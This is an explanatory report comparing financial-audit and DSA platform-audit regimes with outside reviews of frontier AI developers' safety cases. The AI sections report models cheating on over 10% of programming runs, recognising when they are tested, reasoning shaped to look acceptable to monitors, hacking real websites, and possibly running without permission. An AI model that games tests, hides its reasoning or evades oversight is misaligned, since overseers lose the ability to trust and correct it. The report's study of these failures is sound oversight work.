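The British building contractor Carillion collapsed in 2018. In its report on the 2016 accounts, its auditor, KPMG, had named three key audit matters (the British equivalent of critical audit matters): revenue from contracts, revenue from a licensing agreement, and the value of goodwill, which is the amount Carillion had paid for businesses above the value of their identifiable net assets. Minutti-Meza notes that these matters touched on areas where irregularities later allegedly came to light, but he doubts that KPMG's wording would have made an investor question Carillion's estimates. Critics later alleged that KPMG had failed to challenge highly questionable assumptions.

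A reader of that report would have learned that contract revenue was hard to audit, which is true of almost any large builder. It would have been more useful to know whether Carillion's estimates were cautious or optimistic compared with other contractors', or how much lower its profit would be under a less favourable assumption. The rules did not require KPMG to disclose either.

Minutti-Meza argues that auditors have little reason to volunteer new information or doubts about a client's estimates. Clients do not pay more for a frank report. Publicly doubting an estimate risks a dispute with the client's managers, and new information can attract shareholder lawsuits. Investors also struggle to tell a good audit from a bad one, so they cannot easily reward audit firms that do better work. The rules let auditors avoid these risks by choosing key audit matters that the company has already discussed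 elsewhere in its annual report.

Of the 31 respondents to the FRC's consultation in early 2013, 52% had already warned of the risk of boilerplate, although 58% expected the new reports to help readers assess the quality of audits.

Minutti-Meza's review finds that expanded reports can give useful information to people playing the part of investors or jurors in laboratory experiments, while studies of real markets do not consistently find this effect. Part of the reason may be that experimenters hand the report to participants, who have few other sources to consult. Real investors may never open it, or may have heard the same information on a conference call months before.

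### Effects on what managers write

Burke and colleagues found a clearer effect on companies than on investors. When auditors describe a critical audit matter, they refer readers to the relevant note in the accounts, and managers significantly changed those notes. The researchers compared the changes before and after the requirement with changes in accounts it did not affect, and concluded that managers write differently about a subject when they expect people to examine it.

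This does not show that the accounts became more accurate. A manager could lengthen a note on goodwill without changing the estimate, and the additions might be defensive. The market did not react, which suggests that most of the additions gave investors little information. Still, managers responded when an auditor had to name the difficult subject, which is more than a general requirement to disclose judgements often achieves.

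There is mixed British evidence on whether the judgements themselves changed. Compliance Week reports on research that found fewer "abnormal accruals" after the reforms. Accruals are the part of profit that has not yet turned into cash. They depend heavily on estimates, so unusually large ones can mean that managers are flattering their results. Companies also became less likely to meet or only narrowly beat analysts' forecasts, a pattern that is another sign of managed profits. One suggested reason is that auditors gained leverage because they could warn managers that a doubtful figure might end up in the audit report.

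Gutierrez and colleagues, however, found no significant improvement in audit quality after the same reforms. The results may differ because the researchers used different measures or comparison companies. Britain also changed the reports of audit committees, the board members who oversee the accounts, at about the same time as auditors' reports, and both groups of researchers had to deal with this overlap. If managers did become more careful, the audit committees may be part of the reason.

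Some evidence also suggests that disclosures lead to questions. American researchers found that analysts raised many subjects related to critical audit matters in conference calls during the following quarter. When an analyst asks a finance director to defend an estimate on a call, everyone listening may hear a better explanation than the accounts contain.

### Officials with a duty to read

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, passed in 2002 after the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, requires the SEC to review each listed company's disclosures at least once every three years. When scheduling reviews, the SEC must consider, among other factors, whether a company has corrected its past accounts, how volatile its share price is and how large it is.

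If SEC staff have doubts about a report, they send the company a comment letter. They might ask a manufacturer why it treated a deal with a bank as a sale when it had promised to buy the inventory back, or why it has kept the same assumption although the market has changed. The company can explain itself, promise to write a better note next year or amend the report it has already filed. If the staff are not satisfied, they write again.

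The SEC publishes the letters and the company's replies on EDGAR no earlier than 20 business days after the review ends. A reply can contain a fuller defence of a judgement than the original report did, and competitors' lawyers and accountants can see what the staff consider inadequate. Companies that have never received a letter may improve their reports as a result. However, the process mostly changes companies' explanations of their judgements. SEC staff do not repeat the audit, and the end of a review does not mean that the SEC has approved the accounts.

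The FRC reviews accounts in a similar way to the SEC but does not have to review every company within three years. It can write to a company about its accounts and, if necessary, ask a court to order a correction. As with the SEC, most cases end before that stage, so counting court orders would greatly understate what the reviews change.

### How often inspectors fault the auditors

The PCAOB also inspects the auditors, by choosing some of their audits and examining the files. It classes an audit as seriously deficient if the firm had not gathered enough evidence to support its opinion. Each year it inspects the firms that audit more than 100 listed companies, and it visits the others once every three years, according to Thomson Reuters' *Preliminary Inspection Results Show Improvement for Large Audit Firms This Year*. These are the rates for the Big Four firms, Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC,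 by year of inspection:

| | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspected audits with serious deficiencies | 12% | 16% | 26% | 26% | 20% | 8% |

For all inspected firms, the rate was 46% in 2023 and 39% in 2024. The 2025 figure for the Big Four comes from *Big Four Firms Show Significant Improvement in PCAOB Audit Inspection Results* (Flook, 2026), which also gives rates of 34% for BDO and 33% for Grant Thornton, the next two firms. Auditors of brokerages did much worse. Inspectors found faults in 66% of the brokerage audits they selected in 2025, down from more than 75% the year before (*Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says*, Bloomberg Tax, 2026).

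An audit can be deficient even if the accounts are correct, as the PCAOB (2026) explains in its report on KPMG. The auditor may have failed to check a figure that happened to be right. The deficiency rates also do not describe all audits, because the PCAOB picks many of its cases for their risk. Its reports list deficiencies in 8 of 64 KPMG audits and 3 of 64 Deloitte audits, and chance alone could produce a difference of that size in such small samples.

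The figures cover whole audits, so they do not give a separate failure rate for estimates, which are often involved. According to Accounting Today's *PCAOB inspection reports of largest audit firms show improvements*, EY's faults were in its audit work on revenue, income taxes and insurers' accounts, including reserves. An insurer's reserves are its estimate of what it will have to pay on claims, some of which may take years to settle. EY had 3 deficient audits out of 64, down from 18 of 64 a year earlier.

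An improvement that large has made some people suspicious. *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026) calculates that the Big Four's rate would have been 17% if the trend since 2022 had continued, or 14% if the trend is measured from 2023. The actual rate was 8%. The PCAOB had published a staff study to explain the previous year's smaller improvement but offered no explanation for this one.

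Ellis (2026) also reports that the PCAOB's leadership had been replaced and its budget cut within the past year, under deregulatory pressure from the Trump administration. Either better audits or more lenient inspections would lower the rate at which inspectors fault audits, and the rate alone is not enough to tell which was responsible. Inspectors still faulted about a third of the audits they examined at BDO and Grant Thornton, so they probably had not stopped looking for problems altogether. The Center for Audit Quality's *PCAOB Inspection Reports* (2026), which gives the audit profession's view, treats the decline as meaningful progress but adds that inspection findings are not a comprehensive measure of a firm's quality.

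The American system gives audit firms a strong reason to respond to criticism of their quality controls. The PCAOB keeps its criticisms confidential at first, but publishes them if the firm does not address them to the board's satisfaction within 12 months. In September 2026 it released withheld parts of two earlier reports for this reason. The rule gives firms time to fix problems in private, and lets the regulator penalise those that don't without having to win a lawsuit.

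### What carries over to AI developers

The evidence on readership is fairly encouraging for AI disclosure, because it suggests that a document does not need many readers. But the few people who read company accounts closely have an advantage over people who read safety cases. A trader who notices a changed sentence can make money from it without persuading anybody, and the trade moves the share price to reflect what the trader knows. Investors who never opened the report then see a lower price. Somebody who notices that the developer of M, the invented model from earlier sections, has raised its limit from 10% to 15% has to convince a regulator, a journalist or a large customer that the change matters.

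Share prices would be a poor substitute even for a listed developer. A share price reflects the losses that shareholders expect to bear, and most of the harm from an attack on a hospital would fall on patients. A doubtful judgement about one model might not noticeably affect the share price of a company the size of Google, and an unlisted developer has no public share price.

Securities law gives investors another reason to read company disclosures. In the United States, they can sue over materially misleading statements that cost them money, so a law firm can profit from finding one. Under California's SB 53, only the Attorney General can seek penalties. Shareholders could still sue a listed AI developer that misled them about safety, but the people harmed by its model would not benefit. More liability would not necessarily make disclosures franker, since fear of lawsuits is one reason auditors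 say so little about their clients' estimates.

Company accounts are also easier to compare than AI developers' risk disclosures. Two retailers calculate revenue under similar rules, and an analyst can ask why one expects far fewer customers to default than the other. AI developers choose their own tests, thresholds and words for risk, so "low" at one company may be "moderate" at another. Many accounting estimates can also be checked against what happens within a few years, when a court rules or a customer fails to pay. A developer that wrongly judges a catastrophe to be very unlikely may never find out, because even if the risk were ten times larger than it thought, the catastrophe would probably not happen in any given year.

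The method of comparing a document with its predecessor should carry over well, because a reader can compare M's framework with last year's without knowing how any other company defines its limit. Anthropic's rewritten thresholds for automated research and biological and chemical weapons are an example of a change worth looking for. But nobody has shown that changed wording in safety documents predicts trouble, and there are too few developers to test this the way Cohen and colleagues tested company reports.

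A duty on officials to read disclosures would also suit AI developers, but reviewing each developer every three years would not, because an official might not reach M until its developer had replaced it. A useful rule would require a review whenever a developer releases a model or materially changes the argument for its safety. It would also require officials to publish their questions and the developer's answers, after removing dangerous details.

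Expanded audit reports suggest what to ask of an AI auditor. If the auditor had to name the judgement it found hardest to assess, M's developer might explain the 10% limit more fully, as American managers did in their notes. But an auditor's statement that "the choice of threshold involved significant judgement" would be no more useful than KPMG's remarks on contract revenue. The auditor would need to report which other limits it had considered, and that M would have failed at 5%.

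## What outside reviewers found when they checked developers' arguments

METR and a team organised through Arcadia Impact's AI Governance Taskforce published four detailed reviews of frontier developers' safety arguments between October 2025 and May 2026. METR reviewed three of Anthropic's arguments, and the Arcadia team reviewed Google DeepMind's safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The reviewers found gaps in all four arguments, some of them only because Anthropic shared unpublished material. METR still accepted Anthropic's conclusion each time, though in one case only because of evidence from outside Anthropic's report.

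| | Anthropic's 2025 pilot | Anthropic on Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic on automated research | Google DeepMind on Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | METR | METR | METR | Barrett and colleagues |
| Published | October 2025 | March 2026 | May 2026 | April 2026 |
| Time from start to publication | 10 weeks | 4 weeks | 9 weeks | About 3 months' work |
| Unpublished material | Full report, internal review, checklist answers, one interview | Full report, draft internal review, answers to over two dozen questions | Supplement on the evidence, internal review, survey questions | None, apart from a clarification of the main claim |
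| Did the argument hold up? | Mostly | Partly | No | No |
| Did the reviewers accept the conclusion? | Yes | Yes | Yes, on other evidence | Not on the evidence given |

### A survey of 16 employees

Anthropic's February 2026 risk report argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and its less capable models posed a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. The worry is that a model able to do researchers' jobs could speed up dangerous work, including the development of more powerful AI. The argument had three steps:

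1. Opus 4.6 cannot fully automate AI research and is not close to doing so.
2. AI research is an early indicator for other fields, so a model that cannot automate it probably cannot automate them either.
3. The risk from automated research in any field is therefore very low.

Most of Anthropic's tests for the first step had become too easy for Opus 4.6, so the company relied mainly on an internal survey of 16 employees. It asked them whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. The most sceptical answer available was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. Employees who put the chance at 45% or at 0.1% would both have chosen it. Even if all 16 chose it, the survey could not establish that the risk was very low. METR suggested adding an option for a chance below 1% or letting people write in a percentage.

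According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), five of the 16 employees did not choose "unlikely" at first. Three said the model would probably reach that level within three months, and two said it already could. Anthropic contacted all five and concluded that they had either been thinking of a different or easier threshold or become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It then reported that none of the participants believed Opus 4.6 met the threshold. But one of the five had never directly answered the question, and METR wrote that Anthropic had miscounted this missing response as a negative one.

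The follow-up may have biased the result more than the miscount did. Anthropic followed up only with the five people whose answers implied a higher risk. If any of the other 11 had misread the question in a way that understated the risk, nobody would have found out. METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had put strong pressure on the five, but it saw only summaries of the conversations. Anthropic also told employees in the survey that their answers would help decide whether the model had reached ASL-4, a higher risk level in its safety framework, and introduced the key question as one about capabilities "we don't expect to see".

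Anthropic's argument depended on its decision to look only for full automation, and even a perfect survey could not have shown whether that decision was right. METR points out that AI could take over all the engineering, experiments and analysis while people still chose what to study. This would fall short of full automation but could still accelerate AI progress enormously. METR also wanted an explicit argument for the second step, although it thought the step was probably correct.

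METR said it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had relied only on the evidence in the report. It agreed because its own tests suggested Opus 4.6 could not do such research, and because people had used the model for months without any credible report of it substantially automating a dangerous field.

This gives less support to Anthropic's original decision to release the model than it might seem to, because the months of public use came afterward. There would be no public use to draw on for a model that stays inside the company, such as the two in the August 2026 report that Anthropic does not plan to release widely. The review was also partly out of date when it appeared, because it did not cover Claude Mythos Preview, a newer model whose risk Anthropic had rated higher in April.

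### What unpublished material revealed

A careful reader of the February report could have noticed that it did not account for partial automation, but METR learned of the missing survey answer only from correspondence with Anthropic. METR had discussed the same survey in its March review, where it wrote that all five employees changed their answers after the follow-up. A reviewer who relies on a developer's account can repeat the developer's mistakes, and METR found this one only because it looked at the survey again for its next review.

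For the 2025 pilot, METR gave Anthropic a checklist of assumptions it expected to rely on. It asked the company to confirm or deny each one and to let employees see the answers, so that anyone who knew an answer was wrong could object. One assumption concerned the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. This text is less useful for monitoring if training has pushed the model to make its reasoning look acceptable.

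Anthropic first replied that such pressure had been negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that it might not have been, and revised parts of its report. No outside reader could have found this error from the public text, and the report's writers had apparently missed it too.

METR also wanted to interview employees who had not seen the company's answers, to check for misrepresentation. Anthropic let it contact volunteers and other staff privately, but METR had completed only one interview when it finished the review. That employee's account was broadly consistent with the checklist. METR could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much more computing power had gone into the new model, which it considered material to its assessment.

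Unpublished information sometimes reassured a reviewer in one way and worried it in another. During METR's review of the Opus 4.6 report, Anthropic told METR that one of the experiments had methodological problems and that the model was probably worse at the task than the report said. This was reassuring because the task was to complete a suspicious side job without attracting attention. But the disclosure also made METR slightly more inclined to expect undetected errors in the report's other experiments.

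### What Anthropic changed in response

Anthropic revised its pilot report substantially. An earlier version of METR's review listed 6 significant and 17 minor issues, and the published version lists 3 significant and 9 minor ones. Some of those 12 were new, so Anthropic had resolved more than 11 of the original 23. Bowman and colleagues at Anthropic wrote that they largely agreed with both METR's review and the internal one, though they did not endorse every concern in either. They published the report without waiting to settle the remaining disagreements.

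For the Opus 4.6 report, METR sent Anthropic a draft review after two weeks and received a revised report six days later. METR then dropped 2 significant and 6 minor issues. For example, Anthropic had argued that its training was unlikely to give a model dangerous goals, but had mainly considered reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. METR objected that such goals could also arise at other stages of training. After the revision, METR moved from "mostly agree" to "agree" on that claim.

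METR still had two main objections after the revision. First, it doubted that Anthropic's tests of the model's behaviour were sensitive enough, partly because models may recognise when they are being tested. METR also knew of misbehaviour that those tests had missed, though none of it was severe. In one set of long programming tasks, Opus 4.6 had cheated in more than 10% of runs. Second, Anthropic had little evidence of the limits of what the model could do on its own, since it relied mainly on the survey of 16 employees.

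The same pattern is clearer in METR's research-automation review. METR wrote an updated version expecting Anthropic to disclose that one employee had never directly answered the question, and to add the word "modest" to its description of the software improvements the survey had asked about. These two corrections let METR drop one significant and one minor issue, but four significant and three minor ones remained.

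Anthropic could make both corrections by editing a sentence or two. Answering the other criticisms would have required a better survey, new evidence or a different argument. The reviews therefore seem to have improved the accuracy of Anthropic's reports more than the evidence behind them, at least in the short term. METR's recommendations could still influence later reports. It recommended a larger survey with neutral wording, tests that could put an upper limit on a model's abilities, and monitoring of much more of the work that Anthropic's employees do with its coding tool.

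METR recommends reading the original review instead of the updated one, because the original describes the report as METR received it. The updated review mentions the miscounted answer only in a footnote and an appendix, so someone who read only the main findings could miss it.

### Assurance 2.0 and the search for defeaters

The Arcadia team worked almost entirely from published documents. Google DeepMind clarified the main claim of its safety case before the project started and had a chance to comment on a draft near the end. Barrett and colleagues used a method called Assurance 2.0, in which reviewers check whether any credible doubt remains that could change the conclusion. Reviewers spend less time counting supporting evidence and more time looking for these doubts, called defeaters.

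The safety case for M, the invented model from earlier sections, may correctly state that M succeeded in 3% of test runs. But if the testers used outdated software, that alone could invalidate the argument, and more runs with the same software would not resolve the doubt. The developer would have to repeat the test with better software, change the claim, or explain why it could accept the remaining risk.

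The six reviewers first read Google DeepMind's safety case separately and wrote down their doubts, to avoid influencing one another. They then checked its purpose, scope and definitions. Two of them each took one branch of the argument, examined every step for defeaters (reasons it might fail) and criticised the other's findings. The team also made its own list of ways a model used inside Google might cause severe harm, to compare with the company's.

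The reviewers weighed each test result by asking how much more likely it would be if the claim it supported were true than if it were false. Suppose a model without a dangerous ability fails a test 95% of the time, and a model with the ability fails it 19% of the time. A failure then multiplies the odds that the ability is absent by five. If the test is bad at drawing the ability out, and a model with the ability fails 76% of the time, a failure multiplies those odds by only 1.25.

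Barrett and colleagues did not publish numbers of this kind, because the probabilities would have been highly subjective and the tests overlapped. Instead, they judged that the results moderately supported the claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked top human-level stealth on Google DeepMind's own tasks, but only weakly supported the claim that it would lack such stealth in real use. They reached a similar conclusion about situational awareness. The two people who did this work found that it made them think carefully about the evidence, but that its outputs were not directly useful.

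### Knight Capital and CrowdStrike

The safety case assumed that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm unless they are exceptionally skilled at hiding what they do. The reviewers described two counter-examples. In August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital deployed faulty code that sent more than four million orders in 45 minutes and cost the firm over $460 million. In July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike distributed a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and caused an estimated $2 billion or more in losses in the UK alone.

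At each company, a single faulty change, made by accident, got past the ordinary controls and did its damage quickly, without any need for stealth. A misaligned model with similar privileges might not need exceptional stealth either, so a test showing that it lacks such stealth would be less reassuring.

CrowdStrike is the stronger counter-example because its loss clearly exceeded the $1 billion that the reviewers had set as the threshold for severe harm, while Knight Capital's was less than half that. Google DeepMind could answer that both were accidents, and that its assumption was about deliberate sabotage. But it wrote in its diagram that people under default oversight "cannot cause severe harm", without an exception for accidents, and one good counter-example refutes a claim that broad. Google DeepMind might be able to defend a narrower claim, but it would have to state that claim and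 find evidence for it.

The team also wrote three "counter-cases", structured arguments that the safety case did not justify using the model. They resemble the risk cases that Buhl and colleagues proposed to balance the developer's argument. In one, the team argued that behavioural tests could not establish that the model lacked a dangerous ability. In another, it argued that Google DeepMind had not specified its human oversight well enough to rely on it. In the last, it argued that testing the model was insufficient without evidence about the company's processes and organisation, which safety-critical industries such as aviation and nuclear power also examine.

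These standards are demanding for what may have been a research paper, but the reviewers judged the case as if Google DeepMind had used it to decide on a release. They attributed its shortcomings to the state of the field rather than to Google DeepMind in particular.

### What a review costs

Each member of the Arcadia team worked about one day a week for three months, or roughly four person-months in total for one round of comments. If five developers each produced four major safety arguments a year, reviewing them all at that rate would take 80 person-months, or about seven people working full time for a year. Even if a thorough review took several times as long, money would probably not be the main obstacle.

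Finding the right people may be harder. The team had experience in safety engineering, AI governance, machine learning and AI model testing, and some of its members had never worked on a safety case. Those with the most relevant experience spotted the most problems on first reading. Many of the concerns the team later developed in detail, including that the case was incomplete, were already on its initial list of doubts.

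A short reading by a few experienced people might therefore catch much of what a long review would. Barrett and colleagues write that if they had been in close contact with Google DeepMind, they could have rejected the case early and asked for the missing information instead of spending time reconstructing it. They considered the full method worthwhile, but one of the reviewers, Robin Bloomfield, helped invent Assurance 2.0, so their view is not independent evidence for it.

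Speed is a more serious problem. The review appeared almost a year after the safety case, well past its four-month limit. METR worked faster, but it also reviewed models already in public use. None of the four reviews could have changed the original decision to release a model. Barrett and colleagues expect developers under commercial pressure to want quicker reviews, but leave open whether quicker reviews are possible. One option they raise for further study is to involve reviewers earlier in development, when a defeater could still change the design.

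### Who decides what reviewers may publish

METR does not accept payment for its risk assessments, but developers give it access to their models and free use of them, according to METR's *Featured Research*. It also signed a non-disclosure agreement with Anthropic that let the company check each review before publication. For the pilot, both sides informally understood that the check was meant to protect confidential information, and Anthropic made no changes.

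Anthropic had a general right to veto both of METR's reviews in the first half of 2026 but did not use it, even though the second review said Anthropic's report had failed to support its conclusion. METR was free to say publicly that it was reviewing the reports, so people would have noticed if a review had never appeared. The only redaction was in the Opus 4.6 review, where METR reworded one minor issue to reveal less about how Anthropic had changed the model's training. METR says it wants to limit such veto rights to redactions in future.

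METR had better access for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let it use their most capable internal models and see the models' unedited reasoning. The companies also answered questions about what the models could do and how the companies used and monitored them. METR assessed the risk itself instead of reviewing the companies' written arguments. It concluded that AI agents inside the companies could plausibly have started to run on their own without permission on a small scale, but could not have made such an operation very hard to stop.

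The companies could decide which of their confidential information METR published, but they had no right to approve the report. METR sent them a draft a week before publication as a courtesy and made minor edits in response to their comments.

METR acknowledges that any company could withdraw without the public finding out, as long as it did so before approving the use of its confidential information. Readers therefore cannot know whether a fifth company took part and left when it disliked the findings. METR also says that it mentioned redactions only if it considered them highly relevant to its conclusions. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies. METR says that its work depends on good relationships with developers and that this affected some of its decisions.

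A company that can leave quietly has some influence over a report even without a veto, because the reviewer has a reason to keep it participating. Removing the veto was still an improvement, since a company that stayed to the end could not block a conclusion it disliked. But the change did not become standard practice. When METR later reviewed the misalignment section of Anthropic's August report, Anthropic again had a veto.

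The Arcadia team was criticising a public document, so it needed nobody's permission but had much poorer evidence. Barrett and colleagues also worried that public criticism might discourage developers from sharing safety cases. A detailed argument gives critics more to attack than a vague summary does, so voluntary disclosure may penalise more open developers.

### Who else reads these documents

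There seems to be no public count of risk report readers comparable to the EDGAR logs for company accounts. The known readers are mostly reviewers, journalists and a few bloggers who follow AI closely. One of them published a post, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, the day after the company released the report, summarizing what had changed for people who did not want to read all of it. An earlier post, *Summary and Comments on Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, summarized the pilot report and METR's review of it. Far more people may learn about a risk report from summaries like these than from the report itself.

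Outside readers can challenge a developer's argument without confidential information by comparing it with the developer's other disclosures. Anthropic argued in August that it would probably notice if its models misbehaved seriously. thezvi replied that the company had failed to notice 141,006 test runs in which its models had unintended access to the internet, including three incidents in which they hacked real websites. Anthropic discovered the problem only when events at OpenAI prompted it to review its records.

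But thezvi also found many of the detailed claims hard to evaluate as an outsider. He agreed with some of Anthropic's conclusions but called the evidence for them weak, and he had no way to ask for more. He had doubted that periodic risk reports would be worthwhile, but changed his mind because Anthropic disclosed alarming facts that it could have withheld.

Officials may learn of reviewers' findings without reading the developers' documents. METR provides technical assistance to the European AI Office and works with the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. Neither relationship requires officials to respond to a particular review.

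Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body that elects some of the company's directors, is an internal reader with more influence than outside reviewers. The trust had not used its power to request an external review of the August report, and thezvi thought it should at least do so for the next one. A reviewer appointed by the trust would report to people with some power over Anthropic's managers, instead of negotiating access and publication with the company itself.

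## Does compulsory audit improve self-assessment? Online platforms and hiring tools

METR could review Anthropic's arguments only because Anthropic agreed. The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), by contrast, requires the largest online platforms to assess the risks their services create, pay an independent auditor every year, and publish both the assessment and the audit report. New York City has a similar rule for software that helps employers decide whom to hire. The platform audits have made some hidden judgements public, but auditors have mostly avoided saying whether those judgements were sound. In New York, few employers seem to have published an audit.

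### What the DSA requires

The audit duty covers platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Article 34 requires each of them to assess "systemic risks" at least once a year. These include the spread of illegal products, harm to children and effects on elections. Companies must also assess these risks before launching any feature likely to have a critical impact on them, and must keep the supporting documents. Article 35 requires companies to take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against the risks they find.

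Article 37 requires the company to pay for a yearly audit of its compliance with the act, including Articles 34 and 35. The auditor must reach reasonable assurance, the level used for company accounts, and gives one of three opinions: positive, positive with comments, or negative. If the opinion is not positive, the auditor recommends changes, and the company has a month to adopt them or explain in writing why it will not. Article 42 requires the company to publish its risk assessment, the audit report and its response, though it may remove confidential material.

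A company therefore has to respond to its auditor's recommendations but does not have to follow them. The European Commission can fine the company up to 6% of its worldwide turnover for breaking the act, but a negative audit opinion does not automatically lead to a fine.

These duties will soon apply to OpenAI, a frontier developer. The Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine on 31 August 2026 and gave OpenAI until the end of December to comply, as Erkul Dayanc (2026) reports in *EU subjects ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox to stricter oversight under Digital Services Act*. OpenAI will have to assess how ChatGPT affects matters such as users' mental health, elections and public security.

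### How often auditors said no

Nineteen services published audits in the first round, in late 2024, and 23 in the second, a year later. The fullest count is KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026). KPMG sells these audits and is TikTok's auditor, so it has an interest in the system appearing to work well.

By its count, the overall opinion was negative for 16 of the 19 services in the first round and 19 of the 23 in the second, but a company can receive a negative overall opinion for failing one duty out of dozens. Among opinions on individual duties, the negative share fell from 11% to 6% and the fully positive share rose from 72% to 79%. These percentages exclude duties on which the auditor declined to give an opinion.

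The results varied greatly between duties. These are KPMG's figures for the second round, rounded:

| Duty | Positive | Positive with comments | Negative | No conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tell people promptly what was decided about content they reported (Article 16(5)) | 19% | 19% | 43% | 19% |
| Explain how the recommendation system works (27(1)) | 70% | 30% | 0% | 0% |
| Identify and assess systemic risks (34(1)) | 32% | 45% | 5% | 18% |
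| Consider how the service's own design affects those risks (34(2)) | 41% | 36% | 5% | 18% |
| Take effective measures against the risks (35(1)) | 30% | 43% | 9% | 17% |

Auditors were much more willing to fail a platform for late notifications than for a poor risk assessment. An auditor can look up when a platform sent a message and whether it mentioned the right to complain. Deciding whether a platform has underestimated the harm it does to teenagers takes judgement, and the act gives the auditor no benchmark. KPMG attributes the large number of comments on Articles 34 and 35 to the articles' broad and subjective interpretation.

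Year-to-year changes at a single company can be misleading. Wikipedia was the only service without a negative opinion in the first round, but it had the highest share of negative opinions in the second. Its auditor gave one verdict for each article of the act, and KPMG counted that verdict once for every duty in the article, which can make one problem look like several.

### Platforms supplied the criteria

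An audit needs criteria, and the DSA uses many words, such as "timely" and "frequently", that somebody has to define. Holznagel, in *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits*, expected the auditors to define them. He found that EY, which audited Facebook, copied the wording of the law and added Meta's own definitions where Meta had any. Under its contract with Meta, EY would not give opinions on legal interpretation. Holznagel found no case in the Facebook audit where EY told Meta that a definition was inadequate.

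This at least made the definitions public. Facebook took "timely" handling of complaints to mean within 72 hours. It considered a user to be "frequently" posting illegal content only after seven infringements in a year, and the penalty then started with a 24-hour block. Holznagel considers the second rule surprisingly lenient. Outsiders can now challenge these key judgements. The equivalent for M, the invented model from earlier sections, would be an audit report that revealed the 10% limit and confirmed that M had stayed below it, but did not assess whether 10% was sensible.

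Accepting a company's reading of the law can also make an auditor miss a breach. Article 38 gives users the right to a feed that does not rely on profiling. Campaigners complained that Facebook and Instagram offered this option but did not keep it switched on. EY's audit did not mention the problem. Fabbri (2026) reports in *What the EU’s X Decision Reveals About How the DSA Is Enforced* that a Dutch court later ordered Meta to change its interfaces in a case about the same article, and that Meta introduced a new design in the Netherlands.

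Auditors handled the risk assessments similarly. For YouTube, EY inspected the scoring criteria, the thresholds and the rationale behind each risk rating. Holznagel could not tell whether EY had ever questioned them, and the wording suggested it had not. EY also stated that it gave no assurance on the design, operation or monitoring of YouTube's algorithms, although recommendation algorithms are among the main things Article 34 requires platforms to examine. The Commission's detailed rules for these audits partly explain this. They require auditors to establish whether a platform assessed its risks diligently, but they mostly describe how to check its procedures, and they require tests of the algorithms only where the auditor has "reasonable doubts".

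Auditors were similarly cautious about the duty to assess a major new feature before launch. At least three first-round auditors advised their clients to write a clearer policy on when such an assessment was necessary. None of the three said that the client should have assessed a particular feature. Saying so would have required the auditor to decide what counts as a critical impact. Albert concludes in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* that platforms were largely left to define the standards for judging their own risk management.

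According to the Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Systemic Risk Assessment under the Digital Services Act*, the first round of assessments concentrated on harmful content that users post and contained little about how a platform's design might contribute to harm. Snapchat's assessment had seven pages on well-being but did not address whether recommending adults to children as contacts could lead to unwanted approaches. YouTube's assessment discussed whether the platform's design could be addictive for children and listed its screen-time tools, but did not show that they worked. The institute found few metrics or data in the assessments or the audits.

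### Declining to judge

Auditors gave no opinion on some of the most important duties. EY gave no opinion on 14 provisions for Facebook, including the main ones on systemic risk and the protection of children, because the Commission was already investigating them. KPMG gave no opinion on six provisions for TikTok for the same reason. In the first round, AliExpress, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok all received no opinion on their main risk duties because of Commission investigations.

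Auditors who skip duties under investigation argue that the Commission may hold evidence that they have not seen and that could change their conclusion. An industry group that includes EY, Deloitte, KPMG and BDO recommends this approach in many such cases. Albert suspects that the firms also fear legal trouble if they approve something that the Commission later condemns. Holznagel finds nothing in Article 37 that allows auditors to do this. EY reported that Meta had cooperated fully, so lack of access to the company was not the obstacle.

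Applied consistently, the auditors' reasoning would rule out most audit opinions, because someone else might always hold contrary evidence. An auditor can say what it examined, what it concluded and what it could not see. Financial auditors give opinions on estimates that a court may later prove wrong.

TikTok's risk assessment described a tool that lets children and parents limit daily screen time. Documents released in American lawsuits show that TikTok's teams expected such tools to do little about harmful use by children. The Knight-Georgetown Institute notes that neither the assessment nor the audit considered whether the tool was effective. KPMG could have asked for this kind of internal research, because the DSA entitles an auditor to all relevant data, but the public learned of it through the lawsuits instead.

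### X changes its auditor

X, formerly Twitter, hired FTI Consulting for the first round of audits, and FTI gave opinions on risk duties that the Commission was investigating. FTI was the only first-round auditor to issue negative opinions on Articles 34 and 35. It found that X had not properly assessed how its recommendation system, content moderation, advertising and use of data affected systemic risks. X claimed it had assessed its data risks separately but could not produce the assessment.

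FTI also criticised how X assessed its "Freedom of Speech, Not Reach" policy, under which X leaves some borderline posts online but shows them to fewer people. X counted the policy only as a way to reduce risk. FTI pointed out that leaving the posts up might also create risk, and expected X to weigh both effects.

X refused to carry out FTI's recommendations on these articles, saying that the law was unclear and that the Commission was still investigating and might disagree with FTI. For the second round, X replaced FTI with BDO, which withheld its opinion wherever the Commission was investigating. KPMG records no negative opinion from BDO on any single duty, but BDO's overall opinion was negative because so many investigations were open.

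Albert reads X's switch as an attempt to get a more deferential auditor, but nobody has shown that this was X's motive. The DSA bars auditors from selling related services to a platform in the year before or after an audit, and from tying their fees to the result, but it does not stop a company from dropping an auditor whose findings it dislikes. AliExpress was the only other platform to change auditors between the two rounds. It had moved from KPMG to FTI by 2026, so companies do not always switch to a more lenient firm.

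### What the Commission does with assessments and audits

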